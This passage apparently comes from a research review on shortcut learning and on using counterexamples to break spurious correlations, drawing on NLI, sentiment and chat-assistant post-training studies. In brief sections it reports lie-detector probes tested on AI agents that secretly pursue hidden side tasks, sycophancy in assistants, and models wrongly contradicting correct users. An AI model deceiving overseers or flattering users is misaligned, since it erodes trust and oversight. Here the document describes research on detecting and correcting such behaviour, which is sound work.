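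When the researchers trained the network only on reviews without the word "film", it got 84% right on the same test. It did better on reviews containing "film" than when it had seen the word with only one of the two labels. They found the same effect in photographs of celebrities. A hair-colour classifier trained on data without blond men got 49.8% of them right. When the researchers removed all the other men from the training data too, it got 68.2%.

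This suggests another option for the team that has Spanish prose but no English code. It could discard the English prose and train only on Spanish passages, so that language no longer predicts the label. The classifier would then have to work on English without any in its fine-tuning data, which a pretrained model may be able to do.

A network can apply the intended feature even to a combination of features missing from its training data. In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) trained transformers from scratch on artificial inputs with two equally easy features. When the models learned three of the four feature combinations through weight updates, they classified the fourth entirely by the intended feature. When the three combinations appeared only as examples in the input, the models split evenly between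 the two candidate labels. A pretrained language model with 70 billion parameters relied partly on rules when it learned from examples in its prompt, but a 1-billion-parameter version hardly did. Counterexamples in a prompt may therefore generalize less well to cases they don't cover than counterexamples in fine-tuning data.

The transformer result fits the third-cell experiment, where the correction usually reached the fourth cell unless the shortcut was much stronger. But Dasgupta and colleagues found some exemplar-based behaviour in image networks even after accounting for differences in how easy the features were to learn. Making the intended feature and the shortcut equally strong therefore makes the correct rule more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

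### Removing one group from real datasets

In *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024), Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues removed one combination of label and shortcut from the training and validation data of standard datasets. They repeated this for each combination and averaged the results. They used pretrained networks, with BERT for the text. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, which is not always the missing combination.

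| Dataset | Ordinary training, no group removed | Ordinary training, one removed | Additive correction, one removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62.3% | 43.0% | 78.7% |
| CelebA | 52.0% | 39.0% | 81.8% |
| MultiNLI | 68.0% | 7.5% | 58.7% |
| CivilComments | 61.0% | 55.9% | 67.9% |

In MultiNLI, negation words are the shortcut. When the researchers removed every training example of one class that had no negation word, worst-group accuracy fell below 1%, whichever of the three classes they chose. Accuracy on the other groups averaged about 80%, so the group near zero was almost certainly the one they had removed. BERT had apparently learned that a sentence pair without a negation word could not belong to that class.

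Statistically, this is the right conclusion from the training data. If no English passage in a dataset is code, the estimated probability that an English passage is code is zero. The additive correction, which Mahajan and colleagues call compositional risk minimization, removes the assumption that a combination missing from training has zero probability. It first trains a classifier to predict the concept and the shortcut together by adding a separate score for each. It then combines these scores to predict the missing combination and adjusts for its absence from training.

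They prove that this recovers the missing cell if the two features contribute separately to the distribution of the inputs, similar to how the log-odds add above. Real text meets this condition only roughly, and on MultiNLI the corrected model still did worse than a model trained the ordinary way with every group present. The method also needs a shortcut label for every training example.

### New topics and formats

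A team can fill both conflict cells with counterexamples that all concern one topic. Suppose every English program and every Spanish letter in the training set is about cooking. The rule "sort by code when the subject is cooking, and by language otherwise" then fits the data. The topic plays the same role as the shared licence header in the toy model.

Language models can learn rules that depend on the domain. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) trained OLMo-2 models on artificial data that paired particular sentence templates with particular domains. Accuracy was 0.90 to 0.94 on several tests within a domain, but dropped by about 0.40 to 0.60 when the templates came from another domain. Larger models and instruction-tuned ones had the same problem. This experiment had no counterexamples, so it shows only that a correction could become tied to a domain in the same way.

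*Escaping the SpuriVerse* gives more direct evidence that corrections can carry over, since its fine-tuned image models improved on new kinds of misleading cue. But one model's accuracy on ordinary images dropped by 66.48% after fine-tuning only on misleading cases. Adding ordinary examples recovered much of that loss but reduced the gain on misleading cues.

For lie detectors, the results depend heavily on which correlations the training data breaks. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes on three sets of examples in which truth conflicted with a likely shortcut:

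- **Compliance:** The model must put its answer in square brackets, and the true answer breaks this instruction while the false one obeys it.
- **Likelihood:** Earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so a false answer is more probable than a true one.
- **Persona belief:** The model plays a character who privately believes something false, but the prompt doesn't tell it to express that belief.

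Every earlier probe failed at least one of the three tests. The researchers trained a new probe on elementary facts, with added answers that conflicted with instructions, and it passed all three. The added examples targeted compliance most directly, so the correction seems to have reached other shortcuts as well. But an answer that conflicts with an instruction is often improbable too, so the same examples may have broken two correlations.

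In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) built a much larger set of 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. In many of them, an assistant gives an honest or deceptive answer, and the user then asks something like "Did you answer accurately?" The probe has to judge the assistant's reply to this second question. "Yes" is true after an honest answer and a lie after a deceptive one, and the reverse holds for "No". The dataset includes all four combinations, so neither the earlier lie nor the word "No" alone predicts the label. Where a model had generated its own lies, the researchers added transcripts it had not written, so that the probe couldn't use authorship as a shortcut.

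Their best probe transferred well to tests of AI agents that secretly pursued a second task while using software tools. It scored an AUROC of 0.987 on one collection of tasks and 0.980 on another, although most of its training data consisted of simple, artificial conversations. These scores are much higher than the 0.70 to 0.75 that Hopkins and colleagues found for fine-tuned detectors on new types of lie, but the tests and detectors differed. It is also unclear how much of the result came from the four-way design and how much from the dataset's size and variety. The researchers also had to tailor their questions to the second collection by asking specifically about a hidden side task, because general questions about misconduct caused false alarms in long episodes.

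### What covering both conflict cells buys

Examples from both conflict cells rule out the rules "concept and shortcut" and "concept or shortcut", and a small number can make a large difference. With ordinary training on CelebA, Mahajan and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 27.7% when they removed the blond men (about 1% of the photographs) and 52.0% when they kept them. Some of that gain may have come from a better choice of training settings, because keeping the blond men also put them back in the validation data.

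The empty cell needs its own examples, even if counterexamples elsewhere reduce the overall correlation. Dasgupta and colleagues compared two versions of the celebrity data, both with a correlation of 0.58 between the concept and the shortcut. One version had no examples of one combination, while the other had some of all four. Accuracy on that combination dropped only when it was missing from training. A developer who can collect a hundred more counterexamples should therefore put at least some of them in the empty cell, even if the other conflict cell is much easier to fill.

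Covering every combination of features becomes impractical as the number of suspected shortcuts grows. One concept and three shortcuts, each either present or absent, make 16 combinations. If the four features' effects on the model's score add, the scores for five well-chosen combinations determine the other eleven. If they don't, the model may have learned the wrong rule for any combination with no training examples, and checking each one would take a handful of test examples.

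## How are confounds found and counterexamples written?

Before writing any counterexamples, it helps to find out which suspected shortcuts matter. A developer can list the cues that might predict the label, count how often each one does, and test which ones a trained model follows. For those cues, the developer can then write examples of the cue and label combinations missing from the data, have someone else check the new labels, and keep some of the new examples out of training.

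Most of the evidence about finding confounds and writing counterexamples comes from natural language inference, the task in MultiNLI. Each example pairs a premise with a hypothesis, which can follow from the premise (entailment), conflict with it (contradiction) or do neither (neutral). Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for the main datasets, and their habits left cues to the label in the text.

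### Listing the candidate cues

Looking at how the data was created is a good way to start finding confounds. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) gives examples from SNLI, an inference dataset based on image captions. A worker who needs a contradiction can simply negate the premise, and one who needs an entailment can make the premise vaguer, turning "A dog runs in a field" into "An animal is outside".

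Another quick check is to train a model on a part of the input that shouldn't be enough to determine the label. Nobody can tell whether a hypothesis follows from a premise without reading the premise. Yet ELECTRA-Small, a small language model, got 61.6% of SNLI right from the hypotheses alone, where guessing would give 33.3%. For a sycophancy detector, the equivalent check is to train on the user's messages without the assistant's replies.

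That check reveals that cues exist but not what they are. To find them, Román Jaimes scored every two-word phrase *w* against every label *l*:

score = ln(count of *w* with *l*) × ln(P(*l* | *w*) / P(*l*)).

The phrase "nobody is" occurs 1,784 times in SNLI hypotheses, always with the label "contradiction", and scores 8.3. "In the" occurs 33,127 times, but only 42% of those are contradictions, so it scores about 2.2. An older version of the formula, which uses the count itself instead of its logarithm, ranks "in the" first. The new version also ranks "is sleeping", "at home" and "a cat" near the top, which few people would have guessed.

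Phrase counts can't find cues such as the length of a text or the overlap between two sentences. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) gave a language model batches of training examples without their labels and asked it for surface patterns. The model wrote each pattern as a short line of code that returns true or false for any text, so that the pattern could be counted across the whole dataset. Tools that trace an assistant's failures back to its training data can also suggest candidate confounds.

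### Counting each cue against the label

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models treat word overlap as a sign of entailment. They counted the MultiNLI training pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. Of these pairs, 2,158 were labeled as entailment and 261 were not.

Of those 261 natural counterexamples, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can fit these by learning that such a negation means contradiction, while still relying on word overlap everywhere else. That leaves only 128 counterexamples that the negation cue can't explain, in a training set of almost 393,000 pairs. A developer should therefore also count how many counterexamples can be explained by other cues on the list, like the shared licence header in the toy model.

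To test for the shortcut, McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a test set of 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. In half of the pairs, the words overlap but the first sentence doesn't imply the second. For instance, "The doctors visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctors". BERT got about 84% of ordinary MultiNLI pairs right but none of the pairs with subject and object swapped. Crowd workers got only 76% of HANS right, but their accuracy was about the same whether or not the correct label was entailment.

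With hundreds of candidate cues, some will correlate with a label by chance. Ravuru and Srivastava divided their sample of 5,000 MultiNLI examples into two parts and kept a cue only if its association with a label was statistically significant in both. They also required a minimum odds ratio. For example, the odds of the contradiction label are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present as when it is absent. After they merged near-duplicates and ranked the rest, they had ten cues, including negation in the hypothesis and three kinds of word overlap.

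### Testing which cues the model follows

A model doesn't necessarily rely on a strong correlation in the data. UNMASK therefore applies two tests to a trained model, and a cue has to pass both.

The less demanding test uses training examples that contain the cue but don't have the label it usually predicts. For "never", these are pairs that contain the word but aren't contradictions. If the model classifies them as contradictions significantly more often than pairs without the cue, it may be relying on the cue. But the pairs might also be confusing for some other reason.

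To rule that out, Ravuru and Srivastava had GPT-4o make a small edit that removed the cue without changing the correct label. They used the line of code that defined the cue to confirm that it was gone, and had a different model, Qwen3-32B, judge whether the relation between the sentences had stayed the same. They compared the classifier's predictions before and after the edit, and counted a cue as a shortcut the classifier uses if removing it lowered the probability of the associated label significantly and by more than a small minimum.

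BERT relied on nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa on six. One cue was "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. It had an odds ratio of 10, but neither model relied on it. A developer who ranked cues by correlation alone would have wasted counterexamples on it.

For film reviews, the same procedure found ten cues per dataset. Of these cues, 13 occurred often enough to test, and none of them affected BERT's predictions. The cues were mostly sentiment words. If an edit removes "brilliant" from a review that is still full of praise, a model that has learned sentiment should give the same answer.

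Ravuru and Srivastava used the confirmed cues to rebalance or reweight the existing data instead of writing counterexamples. The best method raised BERT's accuracy on HANS by 12.6 points, to 65.0%. On the toxic comments in CivilComments, balancing by the discovered cues and retraining the final layer raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%. Kirichenko and colleagues had reached 70.1% with hand-labelled groups. Forming the groups from the ten most predictive single words gave 64.8%. Those words were all insults, which are closer to the concept than to the shortcut.

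UNMASK can't detect some confounds that matter for safety classifiers. A line of code can test for a word, a length or a heading, but not for an emotional tone, so the method would miss the confound between emotional passages and lies. It also depends on the confound being partial. If the confound is perfect, the data contain no examples where the concept and the shortcut disagree, so the developer can't run the easier test and has to write some of these examples just to find out whether there is a problem.

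### Cues that are partly relevant

Before breaking a correlation, someone has to decide whether the model should ignore the cue altogether. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, object that for many well-known shortcuts it shouldn't. They describe each feature by two probabilities:

- The probability of necessity is the chance that the correct label would change if the feature were different.
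- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to a text with another label would produce the label in question.

A director's name in a film review has low necessity and low sufficiency, and a good classifier would give the same answer whatever the name. The word "not" in an inference task has high necessity but low sufficiency. It doesn't determine the label, but a reader who doesn't know the "not" is there can't classify "The differential will not grow". Word overlap is similar, since an entailment usually no longer holds when a shared word is replaced with an unrelated one.

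Joshi and colleagues compared word overlap with an irrelevant cue, a "!!" that they added to some MultiNLI hypotheses. They balanced the labels so that neither cue predicted them. A model trained only on examples with "!!" did about as well on examples without it, and vice versa. But a model trained only on pairs with high overlap did badly on pairs with low overlap, especially entailments. They suggest that high-overlap and low-overlap pairs call for different knowledge. High-overlap pairs may require only synonyms, such as "whole week" and "entire week", while low-overlap pairs may require facts, such as that northern Canada is cold. Removing overlap from the model's internal representation sharply reduced accuracy on the hardest group, while removing "!!" hardly changed it.

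When a cue is partly relevant, counterexamples should teach the model what else to look at without teaching it that the cue is irrelevant. A sycophancy detector, for example, should ignore whether the user sounds needy but still consider what the user claimed, because the same reply may be sycophantic after one claim and correct after another.

Ravuru and Srivastava take the opposite view of negation and overlap, calling them logically independent of the label in inference. The disagreement is partly about whether the cue is the word "not" or its meaning. Changing "will not grow" to "will stay flat" removes the word but keeps the meaning and the label, so a model's answer should stay the same. Deleting "not" changes the meaning, so the answer should change too.

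### Three ways to fill a conflict cell

| Method | Starting point | Counterexample | Cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect a natural one | A search of public repositories | An English program, labelled "code" | Concept-only |
| Flip the label and keep the cue | A Spanish program | A Spanish description of what the program does, labelled "prose" | Shortcut-only |
| Keep the label and change the cue | A Spanish program | The same program with its comments, names and messages in English, labelled "code" | Concept-only |

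When applied to English prose, the two kinds of edit fill opposite conflict cells. A developer can therefore cover both cells with either kind of edit by applying it to examples from both classes. Covering both matters because counterexamples from one cell often fail to correct the model's behavior in the other.

Natural counterexamples have no traces of editing, and they resemble the inputs the model will get in use. But they are rare by definition, and they often share another feature, such as the negated premises in MultiNLI.

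To make edits that keep the label, a developer must know the cue and be able to change it cleanly. Even simple edits can go wrong. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) describes earlier work that used a program to swap gendered words, so that "the doctor ran because he is late" became "because she is late". The program didn't change names, even when a name and a pronoun referred to the same person, so it could pair a man's name with "she". For the sycophancy detector, a developer could rewrite a needy message in a brisk tone and keep the assistant's capitulation. This would supply the hard-to-find cases of capitulation to a brisk message, although the assistant never gave that reply to the rewritten message.

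Edits that flip the label can remove a shortcut nobody has identified. If an editor changes only what the new label requires, everything else in the text appears once with each label. Suppose "horror" occurs in 90 negative reviews and 10 positive ones. If editors add a flipped copy of all 100 and leave the word in, it occurs in 100 of each and no longer predicts the label. If they flip only a tenth of each group, it occurs in 91 negative and 19 positive reviews, so 83% of the reviews containing it are still negative.

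### Early experiments with edited examples

The standard experiments on writing counterexamples date from 2019 to 2021 and used models that are very small by current standards. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new HANS-style pairs to MultiNLI, about 8% of its size. BERT and two of the three other models then did very well on HANS. The fourth model did not, because it ignores word order and so could not learn some of the distinctions. The fourth model's accuracy on ordinary pairs also fell from 72.4% to 66.0%, while BERT's stayed at about 84%.

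Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, got much of this benefit with far fewer examples. They used a program to swap the subject and object in hypotheses from MultiNLI, pairing "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" with "16 El Grecos contain this small collection" and labeling the pair "neutral". Adding 1,215 such examples raised BERT's accuracy from 28% to 73% on HANS pairs where word overlap suggests the wrong label. On the HANS pairs with swapped subjects and objects, 405 examples, about 0.1% of the training data, were enough for perfect accuracy, while 101 gave only 53%.

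The correction also helped with sentence types that the program had never produced. With the largest set, accuracy on pairs with an extra prepositional phrase rose from 41% to 89%. BERT had apparently learned about word order in pretraining but hadn't connected it to the task. But accuracy on passive sentences reached only 13%, and Min and colleagues suspect that BERT didn't represent passives well enough. Adding pairs with randomly shuffled words and random labels didn't help, so exposing the model to strange word orders wasn't enough.

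Instead of using a program, Kaushik and colleagues paid crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews while keeping the text coherent and changing nothing else. Workers inserted sarcasm, replaced adjectives or changed "3 stars" to "8 stars". A revision took about five minutes and cost $0.65. The table shows accuracy for BERT and for an LSTM, an older kind of network trained from scratch.

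| Training reviews | LSTM, original reviews | LSTM, edited reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, edited reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 79.3% | 55.7% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 3,400 original | 80.4% | 59.6% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 1,700 original and 1,700 edited | 81.5% | 92.0% | 88.5% | 95.1% |

The last two rows are the fair comparison because they have the same amount of data. Training with edited reviews gave much better results on the edited test than training with extra originals, though BERT scored 1.7 points lower on the original test. In a simpler linear model, words like "horror" and "romantic" stopped predicting sentiment. With the edited data, BERT also did better on reviews from other sources, such as Amazon products (85.1% against 80.0%). That result matters more than the last column of the table, because the same pool of workers wrote the edited reviews for both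 training and testing.

### Edits that change too little

A small edit leaves the shortcut unchanged, but it also leaves unchanged any part of the intended concept that it didn't need to alter. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, use the premise that a lady is standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. An editor can turn an entailed hypothesis into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". The number "two" then appears with both labels, just as a shortcut would, so a simple model learns to rely only on verbs and fails when another hypothesis changes "two" to "three".

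They prove a version of this for a linear model trained on squared error. The concept consists of several features, and the edits change only some of them. Let *a* be the edited features' share of the concept's total squared signal. The concept and the shortcut each have a total signal of 1, and every feature has noise of variance 1. The error is the average squared difference from an ideal model that uses the whole concept and ignores the shortcut.

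Joshi and He conclude that incomplete edits are worse than none when *a* is below about 0.77. Their stated assumptions seem to imply a lower threshold. Without edits, the model gives every feature a third of its signal as weight, and its error works out at 1/6. With incomplete edits, it uses only the edited features, and its error is

(1 − *a*) / (2(1 + *a*)).

The error is larger than 1/6 when *a* is below one half. At *a* = 0.3 it is 0.27, so the edits do harm, while at *a* = 0.8 it is 0.06 and they help a lot. On either threshold, removing a shortcut can do more harm than good if the edits cover only a small part of the concept.

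Joshi and He sorted Kaushik and colleagues' edits to natural language inference examples by type, such as inserting words, replacing single words or adding a negation. They trained RoBERTa on 700 original pairs and 700 edits of one type, and compared it with RoBERTa trained on 1,400 original pairs. The model trained on insertions was more accurate than the comparison model on new insertions (79.3% against 74.9%), but less accurate on word replacements (67.8% against 75.2%) and much less accurate on negations (55.0% against 69.3%). With the total held at 1,400, adding more types of edit tended to improve accuracy on MultiNLI, a dataset from a different source.

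The edits also strengthened two shortcuts, one linking negation to contradiction and the other linking word overlap to entailment. Workers often created contradictions by adding a negation, so negation predicted contradiction even more strongly in the edited data than in the original. On MultiNLI pairs that contain a negation but aren't contradictions, models trained on edited data scored 55.7%, compared with 63.3% for models trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. Dataset builders should therefore repeat the counting step after adding counterexamples.

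More pretraining reduced the benefit of the edits. On MultiNLI, BERT did about equally well with edited and ordinary data, while RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more text, scored 70.0% with the edits and 73.8% without. RoBERTa may already have been able to learn from the varied clues in ordinary examples, and training on the edits may have led it to neglect those clues.

### Generated counterexamples

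Later work has mostly replaced the crowd workers with language models and tried to make the edits more varied. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) allowed larger changes, so the new text resembles the original without copying most of it. In some settings, a sentiment classifier trained on these texts did better than one trained on hand-made edits. But the looser an edit is, the less certain it is that unknown cues in the original will also appear in the text with the other label.

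Román Jaimes targeted known cues with the edits. For each of the 20 highest-scoring phrases, GPT-5-mini rewrote the premise to change the label but kept the hypothesis, which contained the phrase, so each phrase must appear equally often with the old label and a different one. ELECTRA-Small then trained on 14,631 such edits, their originals and an equal number of random SNLI pairs, redrawn for each pass to keep it from forgetting the original task.

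Consistency, the share of edited pairs for which the model gets both the original and the edit right, rose from 63.5% to 81.0%. Accuracy on ordinary SNLI dropped only from 89.4% to 88.4%. But the test edits came from the same pipeline as the training edits and targeted the same kind of phrase, so the model may partly have learned patterns specific to GPT-5-mini's edits.

The word "counterfactual" also covers a method that gives its examples the wrong labels. In *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues, 2025), a program changes a picture slightly until a trained classifier assigns it to a randomly chosen target class, while keeping it typical of that class. The picture is then labeled with the target class, so one that still looks like a waterbird to a person may be labeled "landbird". A new network trained on such pictures correctly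 classified 76.1% of the group it did worst on in Waterbirds, compared with 65.0% for ordinary training.

Because the program picks the target at random, neither the original bird nor the original background predicts the new label. The new network can learn only from the changes, which seem to have had more to do with birds than with backgrounds. These pictures are still not counterexamples in the sense used here, because nobody checked that an edit changed the intended concept. If the first classifier had relied entirely on the background, the edits might have taught the new network to do the same.

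### Checking the labels

A mislabeled counterexample is evidence for the shortcut, and there are few correct ones to outweigh it. Someone other than the writer should label each counterexample, because the writer already knows the intended label. Kaushik and colleagues inspected the edited reviews themselves and rejected about 2%. They showed each inference pair to three new workers, resolved disagreements themselves, and discarded about 9% of the pairs.

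Programs make different errors. Min and colleagues' swap relies on the new sentence not following from the original, but if the buyer met the seller, the seller very likely met the buyer. The resulting wrong labels did no visible harm in their case. Román Jaimes kept an edit only if both GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash approved it, though GPT-5-mini had also written the edits. Ravuru and Srivastava kept the writer and judge separate, and in a manual audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 had the right label. An error rate of 6% is tolerable for measuring an average effect but may be too high for a small training set.

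It also helps to check whether a model can recognise the counterexamples. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT to tell edited reviews from original ones, and it reached 77.3% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that can do this could follow the shortcut in ordinary texts and reverse it in edited ones. For the inference pairs, BERT did little better than always guessing the larger class. If a team's counterexamples are easy to spot, it can put some of the agreeing examples through the same editing process, so that traces of editing no longer indicate a conflict cell.

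### Keeping conflict examples for testing

The test examples should differ from the training counterexamples in more than wording. An edit and its original should be on the same side of the train/test split, since a model that has memorised one has partly seen the other. It also helps to leave whole types of counterexample out of training and test on them. When McCoy and colleagues did this with HANS, BERT handled some of the missing types well but got 0% on passive sentences whose correct label was entailment. The training data still contained passives with the opposite label, so BERT had probably learned that a passive premise means "no entailment". A test limited to the types in the training set would not have revealed this new shortcut.

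A model can score low on generated tests for reasons other than relying on the shortcut. Joshi, Pan and He tested RoBERTa-large on sentence pairs with high word overlap and no entailment. It classified 56.2% of the HANS pairs correctly, compared with 93.6% of the natural pairs in MultiNLI. The HANS sentences contain constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, so part of the gap comes from unfamiliar grammar rather than reliance on overlap. Where natural conflict examples are scarce, they may be more useful for testing than for training.

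*ROM* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), for example, trained a small network to detect overthinking from a reasoning model's activations and stop the model. Reasoning models often overthink by checking or re-solving a problem they have already solved. The paper labelled everything up to the end of the first correct solution "efficient" and everything after it "overthinking". In 273 of the 284 training responses, the first attempt was already correct, so a detector could learn that any second attempt is overthinking and cut off a model that was about to correct a mistake.

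To break the link, they had a language model rewrite correct first attempts as plausible solutions with a wrong answer, then put a correct attempt after each, so that the second attempt counted as "efficient". In other examples, more attempts followed the correct one, and these counted as "overthinking". The opposite conflict, overthinking during a first attempt, is impossible by definition. In a blind audit of 100 responses, people agreed with the automatic labels on which solution was the first correct one in 90 cases, and were within one solution in 99.

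Before the change, the detector's scores predicted whether the model was on a later attempt with an AUROC of 0.78, even after accounting for position in the text. After it, the AUROC was 0.53, close to chance. Wang and colleagues also trained on a subset of the new data no larger than the original set, and the model's answers were only 3.2% longer than with the full data. The answers were 19.4% longer with extra data but no rewritten mistakes, so the benefit came from the counterexamples, not the amount of data.

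The most convincing test used 15 responses in which a model had made a real mistake and then corrected it. The original detector would have stopped 10 of them before the correct solution was complete, compared with 2 for the new one. On 130 responses without a correction, the rate of early stops rose only slightly, from 10.0% to 10.8%. The sample of corrected responses is small, but no rewriting model had edited them, so the new detector can't have succeeded by recognising that model's style.

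## Do counterexamples fix shortcuts in chat assistants?

A classifier makes one kind of decision, but a chat assistant also has to choose between behaviours, such as refusing, correcting the user, writing code or offering sympathy, depending on the message. Developers teach these behaviours in post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. They usually combine many smaller datasets, each built to teach one behaviour. The people who write a coding dataset have little reason to check whether their prompts are worded differently from those in the other datasets. If the prompts do differ, their wording predicts the behaviour, and the combined data contain an unintended confound.

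*Chunky Post-Training* takes its name from these chunks of data. It gives examples from Tülu 3, whose developers at the research institute Ai2 published all its training data. The word "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of those occurrences are in a single coding dataset. The trained model sometimes responds to an elaborately worded question about language by writing code. The data also includes 220 prompts that teach the model that Ai2 created it, and it sometimes says Ai2 created other companies' models too.

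In both cases, the data show when to use a behaviour but rarely when to leave it out. A counterexample would contain the cue without the behaviour, such as a formally worded grammar question answered in plain prose, or a question about who made Claude answered with "Anthropic".

### Finding failures and tracing them to data

An assistant has so many behaviours that no developer can list every cue that might trigger one by mistake. The researchers therefore built a search tool called SURF (Surfacing Unintended Response Failures). The developer describes a failure, such as contradicting a user who is right. A language model writes about 360 prompts, each combining up to five attributes, such as being in Russian or mentioning cars, from a long list. The assistant answers them, and a judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how clearly it shows the failure. In the next round, attributes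 from the highest-scoring prompts come up more often. The scores usually level off after 5 to 15 rounds. SURF needs only the assistant's answers, so it also works on commercial models.

The researchers ran the search on seven assistants, most of them commercial models from late 2025, and kept 75 prompts for each model and type of failure. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrongly contradicted the user on 52% of its prompts, Claude Opus 4.5 on 9% and Tülu 3 on 85%. These were the worst prompts the search could find, so the percentages don't measure how often ordinary users encounter the problem. The failures didn't depend on exact wording, since failure rates dropped only slightly, and mostly stayed in the tens of percent, when the researchers rephrased prompts in 20 ways and sampled 100 answers to each version.

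In one of these failures, a user asks Haiku "Is 5+8=13?" and it says this is incorrect, then gives the correct answer as 5+8=13. The researchers tried 60 versions of a similar question, 20 times each. Haiku answered "no" every time to "Is 2+5=7?" and "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?" or "Isn't 2+5=7?". Haiku can evidently do the sum, so something in the phrasing must trigger the denial. Anthropic doesn't publish its training data, so outsiders can't check where this behavior came from.

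Counterexamples can fix shortcuts in Tülu 3. A second tool, TURF (Tracing Unintended Responses via Features), traces failures back to the training data. First, a language model writes ten short descriptions of every training prompt and ten of every response, and TURF groups the prompt descriptions into 25,000 clusters. When the assistant gives a bad answer, one judge model describes the answer without being told what was wrong with it, and another picks the descriptions that best account for the failure. TURF then finds the 1,000 most similar response descriptions in the training data and counts which kinds of prompt they came from. The suspected cue is the feature of the user's prompt with the highest count. For the unwanted code, that feature was formal vocabulary, with a count of 831 out of 1,000.

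A feature that is common throughout the data can get a high raw count for any behaviour. The phrase score that ranked "in the" as the most suspicious cue in an inference dataset has the same weakness. TURF therefore identifies possible causes of a behaviour, and confirming one requires changing the data and retraining.

### True and false inventions

Tülu 3's data include a set of about 11,000 prompts that train the model to disagree with users and reject false premises. About 250 of these are questions about inventions that never happened. One is about when James Watt invented the airplane, and the response is that he didn't. After training, the model also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, although he did.

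Here the intended concept is that the claim is false, and the shortcut is the form of the question:

| | Asked as "When did X invent Y?" | Asked in some other way |
|---|---|---|
| False claim | Agreeing cell: about 250 prompts, rejected | Conflict cell (concept-only): other false premises, rejected |
| True claim | Conflict cell (shortcut-only): rare or missing | Agreeing cell: ordinary questions, answered |

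The researchers trained models on varying numbers of two kinds of examples, false inventions with rejections and true inventions with proper answers. The models denied true inventions less often when the researchers added examples of true inventions or removed some of the rejections. Every version still rejected more than 90% of the false inventions, so the models had not just stopped denying everything. The counterexamples therefore seem to have taught the models to use what they already knew about who invented what.

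Leaving out the whole set of 11,000 lowered the background rate at which models denied true inventions, so the 250 prompts were not the only source of the problem. A developer who balances one type of question may still see some wrongful denials, because training on the related data makes the model contradict people more generally.

The link also depended on what came before the question. Wrongful denials were less frequent when other exchanges came first, even if those exchanges also rejected inventions. The model had apparently learned to deny a short invention question at the start of a conversation. Similarly, SURF found fewer failures in Claude models, though still some, with Anthropic's published system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation. Testing without the system prompt may therefore overstate the problem for users of the finished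 product, while testing with it may miss failures that affect developers who use the bare model.

### A phrase that no counterexample can explain

Tülu 3's habit of adding "I hope it is correct" to two-part maths answers is harder to correct with counterexamples, because the model can only match how often the phrase occurs in its training data. It occurs in 93% of the training answers to such questions, or more than 100,000 examples. Models trained without the phrase never used it, so the habit didn't come from pretraining.

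Suppose 100,000 answers contain the phrase and make up 93% of the total. Lowering that share to 10% would take almost 900,000 more answers without the phrase, nearly as many as the 940,000 examples in Tülu 3's fine-tuning set. Deleting the phrase from the existing answers would be much easier.

If a behaviour is right for some prompts with the cue and wrong for others, and the model can tell these prompts apart, counterexamples can teach the model when to use the behaviour. If the behaviour is never wanted, the developer should remove it from the data.

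### Later training and larger models

The later stages of training generally didn't remove these links in Tülu 3. Its developers released versions of the model from after supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, so the researchers could follow each link through all three stages. They added the cue to otherwise unchanged prompts and measured how much the behaviour increased. Some links grew stronger in the later stages and others grew weaker, and the researchers couldn't predict which.

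One shortcut survived even though the final training stage rewarded correct maths answers. In one of the maths datasets, 23% of prompts contain LaTeX, a markup language for formulas, compared with 0.07% in the others. About 65% of that dataset's responses use a Python tool for algebra. Tülu 3 can't run the tool, so it makes up the output. Adding LaTeX to ordinary maths problems raised Tülu 3's use of the tool by 50% and lowered its accuracy.

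The versions of Tülu 3 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters were all fine-tuned on the same data. The smallest was affected most consistently, but the largest had learned the links too.

### Teaching a model to ignore the user's opinion

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) had already used counterexamples on a larger scale against sycophancy in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*. The intended concept was whether a claim was true, and the shortcut was the user's opinion of it. They turned labelled texts from 17 public datasets into true and false claims, such as that "this movie is great" does or doesn't express positive sentiment. In each prompt, a user introduced as a professor agreed or disagreed with the claim and asked what the model thought. A program chose the claim's truth and the user's opinion independently at random, so all four combinations were about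 equally common and the opinion didn't predict whether the claim was true.

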